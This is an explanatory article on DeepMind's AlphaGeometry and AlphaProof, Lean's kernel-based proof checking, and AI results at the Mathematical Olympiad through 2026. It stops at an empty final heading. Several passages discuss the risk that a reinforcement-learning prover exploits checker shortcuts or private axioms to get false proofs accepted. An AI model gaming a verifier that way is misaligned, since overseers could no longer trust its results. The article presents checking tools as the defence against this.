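# AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry: DeepMind's formal mathematical reasoning and what it signals for AI safety

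## Machine-checked proof and the AlphaGeometry systems

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are AI systems from Google DeepMind that find mathematical proofs a computer can check. AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, works on plane geometry. AlphaProof followed in July 2024 and covers other branches of mathematics. Together with an improved AlphaGeometry, it reached a silver-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in such systems because some proposals for controlling powerful AI require proving that a system cannot do certain things before anyone uses it. Making proofs easier to produce would help these proposals, but how much depends on what a machine-checked proof guarantees, which is narrower than what people usually mean by "proved".

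### Formal proof and Lean

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, skipping steps that a trained reader can fill in, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof spells out every step in a language exact enough for a program to check each one against fixed rules. Hardly anyone would write all of this by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, a program that fills in routine detail and checks the result. The leading one, Lean, was created by Leonardo de Moura and appeared in 2013. It has more users than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users have built Mathlib, a large public library of formalized mathematics that newcomers can build on.

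A very small theorem is enough to show how Lean works. Let P and Q stand for any two statements. If "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. In Lean this becomes:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  cases h with
  | intro a b =>
    constructor
    · exact b
    · exact a
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and the arrow for "implies". The lines after `by` are tactics, the commands that advance a proof. Lean keeps track of the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and of the facts available for proving it. The command `intro h` assumes "P and Q" under the name h, which leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Then `cases h` splits h into a proof of P, named a, and a proof of Q, named b. Next, `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, and the two `exact` lines prove these with b and a.

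*Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial, describes tactics as instructions for building a proof term, the object that Lean stores as the proof. For this theorem, the term is a one-line function that takes a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q, and returns the pair in reverse order. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks that the term fits the theorem's statement. The kernel would reject a function that returned the pair in its original order.

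Real tactics can be far more elaborate than these. Some search the library, some do heavy algebra, and some contain bugs. The kernel's check depends only on the finished term and the statement, not on how the tactic produced the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is kept small and separate so that users can have a rich, complicated assistant, while anyone who distrusts it can extract the terms and check them without it.

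The same separation lets an untrusted program search for proofs. Finding a proof may take years of work or thousands of failed attempts, but checking a finished one is mechanical. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, consider this design a natural fit for mathematics with AI. A language model that is wrong nine times in ten is poorly suited to writing prose proofs, because a person has to read all ten to find the correct one. If the proofs are formal, the kernel can do the checking, and the nine failures use only computing time.

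The kernel can also check proofs during reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from a reward for what works. AlphaProof, unlike AlphaGeometry, learned this way. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by de Moura, warns that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." If the kernel accepted some false proofs, a system rewarded for accepted proofs could easily learn to produce them.

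Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem into a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and replays it through the kernel. According to Lean's page on the tool, a pass guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the trusted file and uses no axioms (assumptions taken without proof) beyond a permitted list. Programmers have also written their own kernels, and the Lean Kernel Arena tests these on a shared set of cases, including proofs that a sound checker must reject.

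The manual still lists some things a user has to take on trust. Most are technical, such as the soundness of Lean's logic and the absence of bugs in the kernel. The other is that the statement in the trusted file is correct, because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who translates a school problem without noticing this may end up with a valid proof of a different theorem. This kind of mistake is usually called misformalization. A careful reader can usually catch it in an olympiad problem, but it is much harder to catch when the statement is supposed to say that an AI system is safe.

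### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, first held in 1959. Contestants work on six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Solving them requires no university mathematics but usually takes insight, which made the contest a popular test for AI.

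*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry when very few geometry proofs existed in Lean, and even stating most olympiad geometry problems there would have taken a great deal of groundwork. AlphaGeometry instead used a small specialized language that can express that three points lie on a line, that four lie on a circle, that two segments or two angles are equal, and a few similar facts. The statement `eqangle b a b c c b c a` means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. Because the language is so simple, it cannot express an inequality or a problem about an arbitrary number of points.

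AlphaGeometry has two parts. One is a symbolic engine, an ordinary program with no learning in it, which derives everything it can from the given facts. Part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". The rest does algebra. It gives each line a variable for its direction, so that "these two angles are equal" becomes "these two differences are equal", or

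a − b − c + d = 0.

Equal ratios of lengths also become linear equations once the engine replaces lengths with their logarithms. The engine stores each equation as a row in a table and uses Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such systems, to find what follows from them. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because both 2b and 2d equal a + c. The engine alternates between its rules and this algebra, using the results of each in the other, until it finds nothing new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

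Often the engine has still not reached the conclusion at that point. Many olympiad problems can be solved only with an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention. The engine cannot generate these constructions, and there are infinitely many candidates, most of them useless. The other part of AlphaGeometry, a language model, takes the problem as input and proposes one construction. The engine then runs again on the enlarged diagram, and if it stalls, the model proposes another.

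Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a school theorem: if the sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then so are the angles at B and C. The engine first fails to find a proof. The language model then proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The three sides of one triangle therefore equal those of the other, so their corresponding angles are equal too. Since D lies on BC, the angles of these triangles at B and C are also the angles of the original triangle, which proves the theorem. If the model had proposed a useless point, the engine would have found no proof. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the engine makes all the deductions.

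On hard problems, AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sequences of suggested constructions and extends them for up to 16 rounds, while 10,000 processors run the engine.

### A hundred million theorems without a human author

A language model learns from examples, but nobody had a large collection of machine-readable geometry proofs, so Trinh and colleagues made their own. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them, and recorded what it derived. For each derived fact, a second procedure worked backward through the deductions to find the starting conditions the fact needed.

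The model could also learn to construct things from this backward step. Suppose a random diagram contains an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of its base, and the engine derives that the base angles are equal. Stating that conclusion takes only A, B and C, but its proof uses D. The procedure therefore moves D from the problem into the proof, as a step the solver must think of. This produces a problem that no person devised and whose solution requires an auxiliary construction. A pruning step deletes extra points and reruns the engine, leaving out any point that isn't needed to reach the conclusion.

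The work took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which about 9 million contained at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. None of the olympiad problems in the later test appeared in the data. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model with 151 million parameters on the full set, then trained it further on the 9 million proofs with constructions.

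### The test on 30 olympiad problems

The researchers tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward, translated into the system's language. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The best earlier method solved 10, and the average gold medalist scored the equivalent of 25.9. The researchers also tested parts of the system separately and tried the engine with other sources of constructions.

| Solver, as Trinh and colleagues tested it | Solved, out of 30 |
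|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing the whole proof | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier solver | 10 |
| Full engine: rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, model trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, model without the further training | 23 |
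| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

More than half of the 25 problems therefore needed no language model. Adding the new algebra doubled the number of problems that the deduction rules solved alone. The language model then added 11 more, while hand-written rules used in its place added 4. A much smaller search, with 8 sequences of constructions instead of 512, still solved 21.

The comparison with medalists is loose. A student who earned four points out of seven counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem, while a program gets either one or zero. Students also read the problems in ordinary language, whereas people translated them into a formal language for AlphaGeometry. The 30 problems include only those that could be expressed in that language, about three quarters of the relevant geometry problems. The proofs were readable, though. The coach of the US olympiad team reviewed the solutions for 2000 and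 2015, years in which AlphaGeometry solved all the geometry problems, and recommended full marks.

Translation affected one of AlphaGeometry's more attractive results. On the first problem of the 2004 IMO, the system did not need one of the given conditions, so it proved a more general theorem. But Trinh and colleagues point out that the original problem asks for a point between B and C, while the general theorem guarantees only that the point lies on the line through them. The solution was correct for the translated statement, which was weaker than the original.

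### Solvers without a language model

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) challenged the baseline of 10 solved problems within three months. Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran it on the same 30 problems, translating them by hand into the format of JGEX, an existing geometry program. It solved 15, although JGEX could not express 4 of the 30. Fourteen of the solutions took less than five seconds on a laptop.

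Two of the 15 were problems AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run side by side without a language model, solved 21, slightly below the average silver medalist's 22.9. Sinha and colleagues describe that combination as classic, which is only partly fair because the AlphaGeometry team developed the algebraic half of the engine. Wu's method also doesn't produce a proof that a person could read. Still, AlphaGeometry's lead over the older methods had shrunk from 15 problems to 4.

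In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the engine to run about twenty times faster, then added auxiliary points at random. This solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, uses no neural network. It computes the coordinates of possible points and gives priority to those in special positions, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle. HAGeo solved 28 of the problems within an hour and a half on one 64-core machine.

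They also compiled a larger and harder set of 409 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of these, random points 204 and HAGeo 263, with a roughly comparable number of attempts for each. The comparison does not show AlphaGeometry at its best, because it followed only 16 sequences of constructions to fit the time limit, compared with 512 in the original test. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the better engine and how much from the choice of points. Even so, the language model looks less important than it did in the original table. In this area of mathematics, most of the success seems to have come from an exact engine fast enough to test thousands of guesses, which did not have to be very good. None of the solvers did well on the 65 hardest problems. AlphaGeometry solved 2, and HAGeo solved 9 with four times as many attempts as before.

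Duan and colleagues also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proofs. Step 9 of its solution to the first problem of 2020 assumes, without justification, that three points lie on a line. They therefore count AlphaGeometry's score as 24, and suspect a programming error. AlphaGeometry has no separate checker like Lean's kernel, so the correctness of its proofs depends on the engine that derives the steps, a large program tuned for speed. One false step in 25 proofs is a good record by human standards, but it went unreported for almost two years, and a small independent checker is designed to catch this kind of mistake.

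### AlphaGeometry2

DeepMind's own successor, AlphaGeometry2, was part of its 2024 olympiad system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Its expanded problem language can express questions about the size of an angle, linear equations between angles or lengths, and what happens to one point as another moves. It also accepts diagrams that can't be drawn one point at a time. These changes raised the language's coverage of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 from 66% to 88%. It still doesn't cover inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or problems about n points.

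The engine became more than 300 times faster and gained a technique familiar to human solvers. Suppose X is the point where two lines meet, and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It can be easier to construct a point X′ where the first line meets the circle, then prove that X′ lies on the second line, which makes X and X′ the same point. The old engine could not use this argument because it treated points with different names as different points.

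The language model is now built on Google's Gemini and was trained on around 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of them include auxiliary constructions, up from 9% previously. Before making a suggestion, the model now receives lists of what the engine has already derived, what it could derive if the goal were true, and what only appears true in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel with different settings, some proposing one point at a time and others a whole group. A search that fails adds the facts it has proved about the original diagram to a store shared with the other searches.

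Chervonyi and colleagues divided 25 years of IMO geometry into 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of them (84%), while the first version would have solved 27 (54%) and the average gold medalist 40.9. Part of the improvement comes from the new system's wider language, which can express 44 of the problems, up from 33. AlphaGeometry2 solved 38 when it ran a single search instead of several in parallel, and its engine alone solved 16.

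Variety in the model's suggestions mattered here too. Of the 26 problems that needed a construction, it solved 2 when it gave only its most likely suggestion, with no search, and 9 when it gave 32 varied suggestions. On a separate set of 30 very hard problems, which olympiad committees had considered but never used, the full system solved 20.

Some of AlphaGeometry2's constructions surprised the experts. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers on the IMO 2024 geometry problem, but AlphaGeometry2 added one point that made several pairs of triangles similar. It finished within 30 seconds, and its solution received all seven points. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists the two AlphaGeometry systems among the first competitive AI results at the olympiad, before general language models began to write full solutions in ordinary prose.

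At IMO 2024, people translated the geometry problem into the system's formal language by hand. Chervonyi and colleagues later used Gemini to do this, giving it a few dozen example translations, and it correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. At IMO 2025, the automated system read the geometry problem in natural language and solved it in 20 seconds.

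## AlphaProof and the silver-medal score of 2024

AlphaProof works in Lean, which can express far more than AlphaGeometry's small language. It has no fixed engine to make deductions, so a neural network proposes every step of the proof. The network learned mostly by practice, with Lean checking the results. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explained how the system works sixteen months after DeepMind announced it.

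### Proving as a game

AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a similar game with one player. The position, or state, is Lean's list of open goals, along with the facts available for proving them. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error, and the search discards tactics that cause errors. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

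Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof that needs seven tactics in a row scores −7, and shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal in two, as `constructor` did in the "P and Q" example, AlphaProof uses the worse of the two parts' scores, not their sum. If one part takes 3 tactics to prove and the other takes 7, the score is −7 rather than −10. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. A split into 5 and 5 also takes ten tactics in total, but it scores −5.

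A network with 3 billion parameters guides the proof search. It takes the current proof state as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of the score from that point on, which is in effect an estimate of how many steps remain.

### How the search chooses a tactic

The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof explores many continuations. It stores them in a tree, in which each node is a state and each branch a tactic. Starting from the original theorem, it works its way down the tree again and again. At each state s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

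Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1).

Q(s,a) is high when the tactic seems to bring the end of the proof close. If the search estimates that T steps remain, then

Q = γ^(T−1),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, the discount that Hubert and colleagues list among their search settings, 5 remaining steps give a Q of 0.96 and 50 remaining steps give 0.61.

The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. N(s) counts how often it has chosen any tactic in this state, and N(s,a) how often it has chosen this one. The factor c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and chosen one tactic, with a Q of 0.96, on 80 of those visits. Under the published settings, that tactic's bonus is only about 0.004. An untried tactic gets about 0.32, so even with a Q of 0.61 it totals 0.93 and overtakes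 the first within a few more visits.

The remaining factor, π(a|s), is the probability that the network assigned to the tactic. Because τ is 200, the exponent 1/τ removes almost all the difference between likely and unlikely tactics. A tactic with a probability of 1% counts for about 98% as much as one with a probability of 100%. The network's probabilities therefore matter mainly in determining which tactics enter the tree. The network generates six tactics at each new state, and six more at states that the search keeps returning to.

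At a split, the search favors the branch that looks hardest, the one with the smallest Q, although it does the opposite elsewhere. Every branch has to succeed, so work on an easy branch is wasted if the hard one is impossible. Unlike a chess player, AlphaProof never commits to a move and can return to any earlier state until the attempt ends.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, as an ordinary language model does. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. To improve further through practice, it needed many formalized problems, because each theorem is a new starting position, unlike in chess, where every game starts from the same one. But people had formalized only a tiny fraction of the problems available in ordinary language.

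Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. Lean experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then produced its own translations of problems that already had a correct one, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two equivalent. The researchers added successful translations to the model's training data, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem many times in different ways.

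Many of these statements did not match the original problem, but they were still useful for practice. For example, the school identity a − b + b = a becomes false if it is carelessly translated into Lean's natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at zero. If a is 3 and b is 5, the left side equals 5. AlphaProof can disprove the statement with this example and learn something correct about Lean, even though the disproof doesn't apply to the identity the translator had in mind. For this reason, the training program had AlphaProof try to prove a statement half the time and disprove it the other half.

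The program also chose which problems AlphaProof attempted. It favored new problems and those AlphaProof had solved only some of the time, and it rarely assigned a problem again after twelve successes in a row. Each recent failure on a problem raised the search budget for the next attempt by 17%, up to a limit. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

The practice phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days. By the end of practice, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the 80 million statements. It could also solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with a short search of 300 passes through the tree, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far longer searches.

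### Training on a single problem

When even a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time RL, which means it trains further on that problem. Gemini writes variations on the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and similar problems. The most promising variations become the seeds for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on these variations and the original problem.

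The variations matter because the network learns only from successful attempts. It would learn nothing from a thousand failed attempts at the original problem, but some of the variations are easy enough to prove, and those proofs may contain ideas that help with the original.

Hubert and colleagues measured both kinds of extra effort on three sets of problems they had kept out of AlphaProof's Lean training data. The first, miniF2F, contains high-school competition problems. The second contains 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. The third contains 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

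| System and average compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), compute not given | 88.9% | not given | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

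DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the strongest of the earlier systems in the comparison. The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable because AlphaProof was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark. But AlphaProof scored far higher on the Putnam problems, even with only two minutes per problem.

Further gains required far more compute. Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from 2 TPU minutes to 500 TPU days, raised the score on past IMO problems by 25 percentage points. Scores also varied by subject. At the highest budget, Hubert and colleagues report 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

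The olympiad problems in this test were old, and the pretraining text may have included discussions of some of them in ordinary language. The team had removed all Lean code from that text, so AlphaProof could not have memorized the formal proofs, but it may have been trained on some of the ideas.

### The trial at the 2024 olympiad

The problems of the July 2024 IMO could not have been in AlphaProof's training data. The team halted the system's main training and froze its settings before the problems came out. They also arranged for two outside judges, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected that year's problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem, P4.

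Four of the five ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the experts left a blank in the Lean statement where the answer belonged. P1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. "All integers" is a natural guess for P1, but it fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. The correct answer is the even integers.

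This method eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6. Gemini's guesses included the correct answer every time.

AlphaProof then proved P1, P2 and P6, after two to three days of test-time RL on each. Only five students solved P6, the hardest problem of the contest. The two combinatorics problems, P3 and P5, remained unsolved. Gowers and Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, including AlphaGeometry2's, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. Gold required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

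The obvious objection is that AlphaProof had far more time than the students. Eric Wieser, one of its developers, announced the result on a forum for Lean users, in the thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). Within minutes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, when students given three days would also have solved far more. Gowers agreed that the students would have scored higher. But in comments quoted in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024), he added that the result was well beyond earlier automatic provers and that the times would probably come down. Hubert and colleagues make a similar defense, noting that earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest olympiad problems. That is a good argument that the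 advance was large, but it doesn't make the medal comparison fair, because the 28 points are weak evidence of how the system would do under a student's conditions.

The other objection is that people translated the problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues reply that the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were formally stated, and that contestants also receive the problems in their own languages. The analogy is a bit generous, since a translation into Lean must specify details that ordinary prose leaves open. The experts tried and failed to translate P5 throughout the first day. However, in a side experiment, the team's automatic translator correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. Human translation may therefore have added nothing to the score, although somebody who knew Lean still had to confirm that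 the automatic versions were right.

### Strange proofs and the final check

Lean users who read the published proofs were impressed and a little appalled. In Wieser's thread, Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing." The proof of P2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and carries out the entire argument in the base case, which leaves a trivial induction step. Kim Morrison took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs, and worried about whether future AI systems and mathematicians would be able to understand each other. The scoring rule rewards AlphaProof for using few tactics, but not for making them readable.

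They also disagreed about how useful such a prover would be. Buzzard thought research was a long way off, since olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques. Morrison thought it was closer. Mathematicians often want to know whether a smaller statement is true before they build on it, and a reliable "yes" is valuable even when nobody can follow the proof. Morrison's view has held up better. Aarhus University reports that a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved open problems by May 2026.

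A proof that nobody can follow needs a strict check before it can be trusted, especially if it comes from AlphaProof's search. While testing a tactic, the program temporarily marks the other open goals as proved, using a private axiom that can close any goal. Another private axiom lets it switch from proving a statement to disproving it. Either axiom would make false theorems provable if it ended up in a finished proof.

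Hubert and colleagues therefore run every finished proof through the standard version of Lean, in a file containing the full statement. The kernel checks the proof, and a separate command confirms that it depends on no axioms except the three that Lean users commonly accept:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Choice: if a collection is not empty, a proof may pick an element from it.
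- Soundness of quotients: when a construction groups related objects together, those objects become equal in the result.

A proof that passes Lean's check can fail in a later version of Lean. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Timothy Chow reported an error when he ran one of the published proofs in a newer version. A tactic the proof used had changed. The error didn't cast doubt on the theorem, but anyone who wants to rerun the check needs the original versions of Lean and Mathlib, and Wieser explained where to find them.

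### Errors in translation

The final check applies to the Lean statement, which may itself be wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof's developers tested their automatic translator on 50 representative IMO problems and had Lean experts judge its first answers. It got 60% right overall, with 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics.

AlphaProof also had the least success with combinatorics. Scientific American suggests that the difficulty of translating such problems might explain its two failures at the olympiad. This difficulty cannot be the direct cause, because experts translated the olympiad problems for AlphaProof, but a shortage of well-translated combinatorics problems during training could have contributed.

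People make these mistakes too. Hubert and colleagues found misformalized problems in both miniF2F and the public Putnam set. Some of the miniF2F statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are worse in a way, because anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can succeed without doing the intended mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines defects in Lean test sets, has a category for problems that were ambiguous or false in ordinary language before anyone formalized them.

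A strong prover can find some of these errors. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean prover tested on Numina, a collection in which 19.7% of the problems came from automatic translation. For one of these, it proved the negation of the statement, which showed that the problem as written had no solution. A prover can also expose contradictory assumptions by deriving a contradiction from them.

But neither test catches a statement that is true and provable but slightly different from what its author meant. AlphaProof's developers could detect such differences while training the translator because they had an expert's version to compare with, but a new problem has no such version. Translation has improved a great deal since then. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematical discovery, autoformalization "began to work in earnest" in 2026. Someone still has to read the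 resulting statement and decide whether it is the right one.

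## Gold medals, open problems and the forecasts, 2025 to 2026

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, general language models reached gold at the IMO without using Lean. They had the same problem statements and time limits as the students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. At least one formal prover matched them that summer. In 2026 DeepMind combined the two approaches in an agent that works on open problems.

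### Two gold medals in prose

DeepMind's 2025 IMO entry was Gemini Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the exact threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the team trained it with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, among other things, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching the IMO. The contest's own coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the system or how DeepMind had run it.

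An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems. OpenAI did not work with the IMO and instead had three former medalists grade each proof independently, after which they had to agree on a score. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, quotes OpenAI's researchers saying that the model used no tools or internet access and that they had done very little work specific to the olympiad. OpenAI published the proofs, which are correct but written in an oddly clipped style.

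These results avoid the two main objections to the 2024 medal, that the system needed days of computing and that people translated the problems by hand. The mathematician Terence Tao still advised against simple comparisons with students. He pointed out that a team of students would score far better if they could work on each problem together, or if their leader submitted only the best of six attempts. Neither company said how much computing it had used, and running many lines of reasoning at once is a little like adding students to a team.

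### Why the medals taught little

The research organization Epoch AI was less impressed than most. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen's scale runs from about 5 for an easy olympiad problem to 50 for a "brutal" one.

| IMO 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | yes |
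| P2 | Geometry | 20 | yes |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | yes |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | yes |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | yes |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | no |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. The 2025 contest had one extremely hard problem, and the other five were within reach of earlier systems. In May, Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available, solved P3 when given four tries. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so solving these five problems could not show that language models had caught up with it. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the same five with formal proofs, but that could not show it had caught up with AlphaProof either.

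Epoch AI's argument is convincing about the hardest solvable problem, but Epoch also acknowledges that reliability improved. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of gaps. Without Lean to reject bad attempts, a model that writes proofs in prose has to determine which of its arguments are sound. According to one of its developers, OpenAI's model also recognized that it had no correct solution to P6.

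In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored a perfect 42 at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. It solved all six problems, including P6, which had been an obstacle the year before. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. A model from Huawei also had a perfect score, according to the Ukrainian news report *Математичний тріумф машин* (24 Канал, 2026).

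AxiomProver, a formal prover from the company Axiom, writes its proofs in Lean. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), it solved all 12 problems of the Putnam competition in December 2025, eight of them within the exam time.

### The bet on a gold medal

The 2025 medals also decided a public bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who expects mostly gradual progress in AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks sudden jumps are more likely. In 2021 they looked for questions on which their views led to different forecasts, and the IMO was one of the few they found.

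Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. He gave less than 8% to an AI built before the contest winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, a figure that Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Neither man thought a gold likely, so the scoring depends on how much probability each had given to what actually happened:

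- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

One bit is a factor of two, so on a strict reading, someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. A commenter objected that this was far too strong. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote, since each of them had spent only a few hours on the question.

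The bet was unlikely to settle much because, by their own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and Christiano about 0.04.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in prose or in a formal language, and would trust a company's own grading if it looked defensible. But he would give no partial credit, and developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. The market would resolve to yes if either he or Yudkowsky acknowledged a gold. A later comment on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming." Yudkowsky therefore won the bit. AlphaProof's silver had earned him nothing, because Christiano had said in advance that a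 silver would not surprise him much.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests. To avoid arguments, he defined the hardest problem as P6, but P3 if either P6 is geometry, or P3 is combinatorics and P6 is algebra.

In 2024, P3 was combinatorics and P6 was algebra, so the rule picks P3, which AlphaProof did not solve. This result is a little awkward because AlphaProof did solve P6, which students found hardest, although not within the time limit. In 2025, P3 was number theory and P6 was combinatorics, so the rule picks P6, which neither Gemini nor OpenAI's model solved. Christiano was right on this forecast, although the perfect scores came only a year after his deadline.

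### What a gold medal says about the pace of AI

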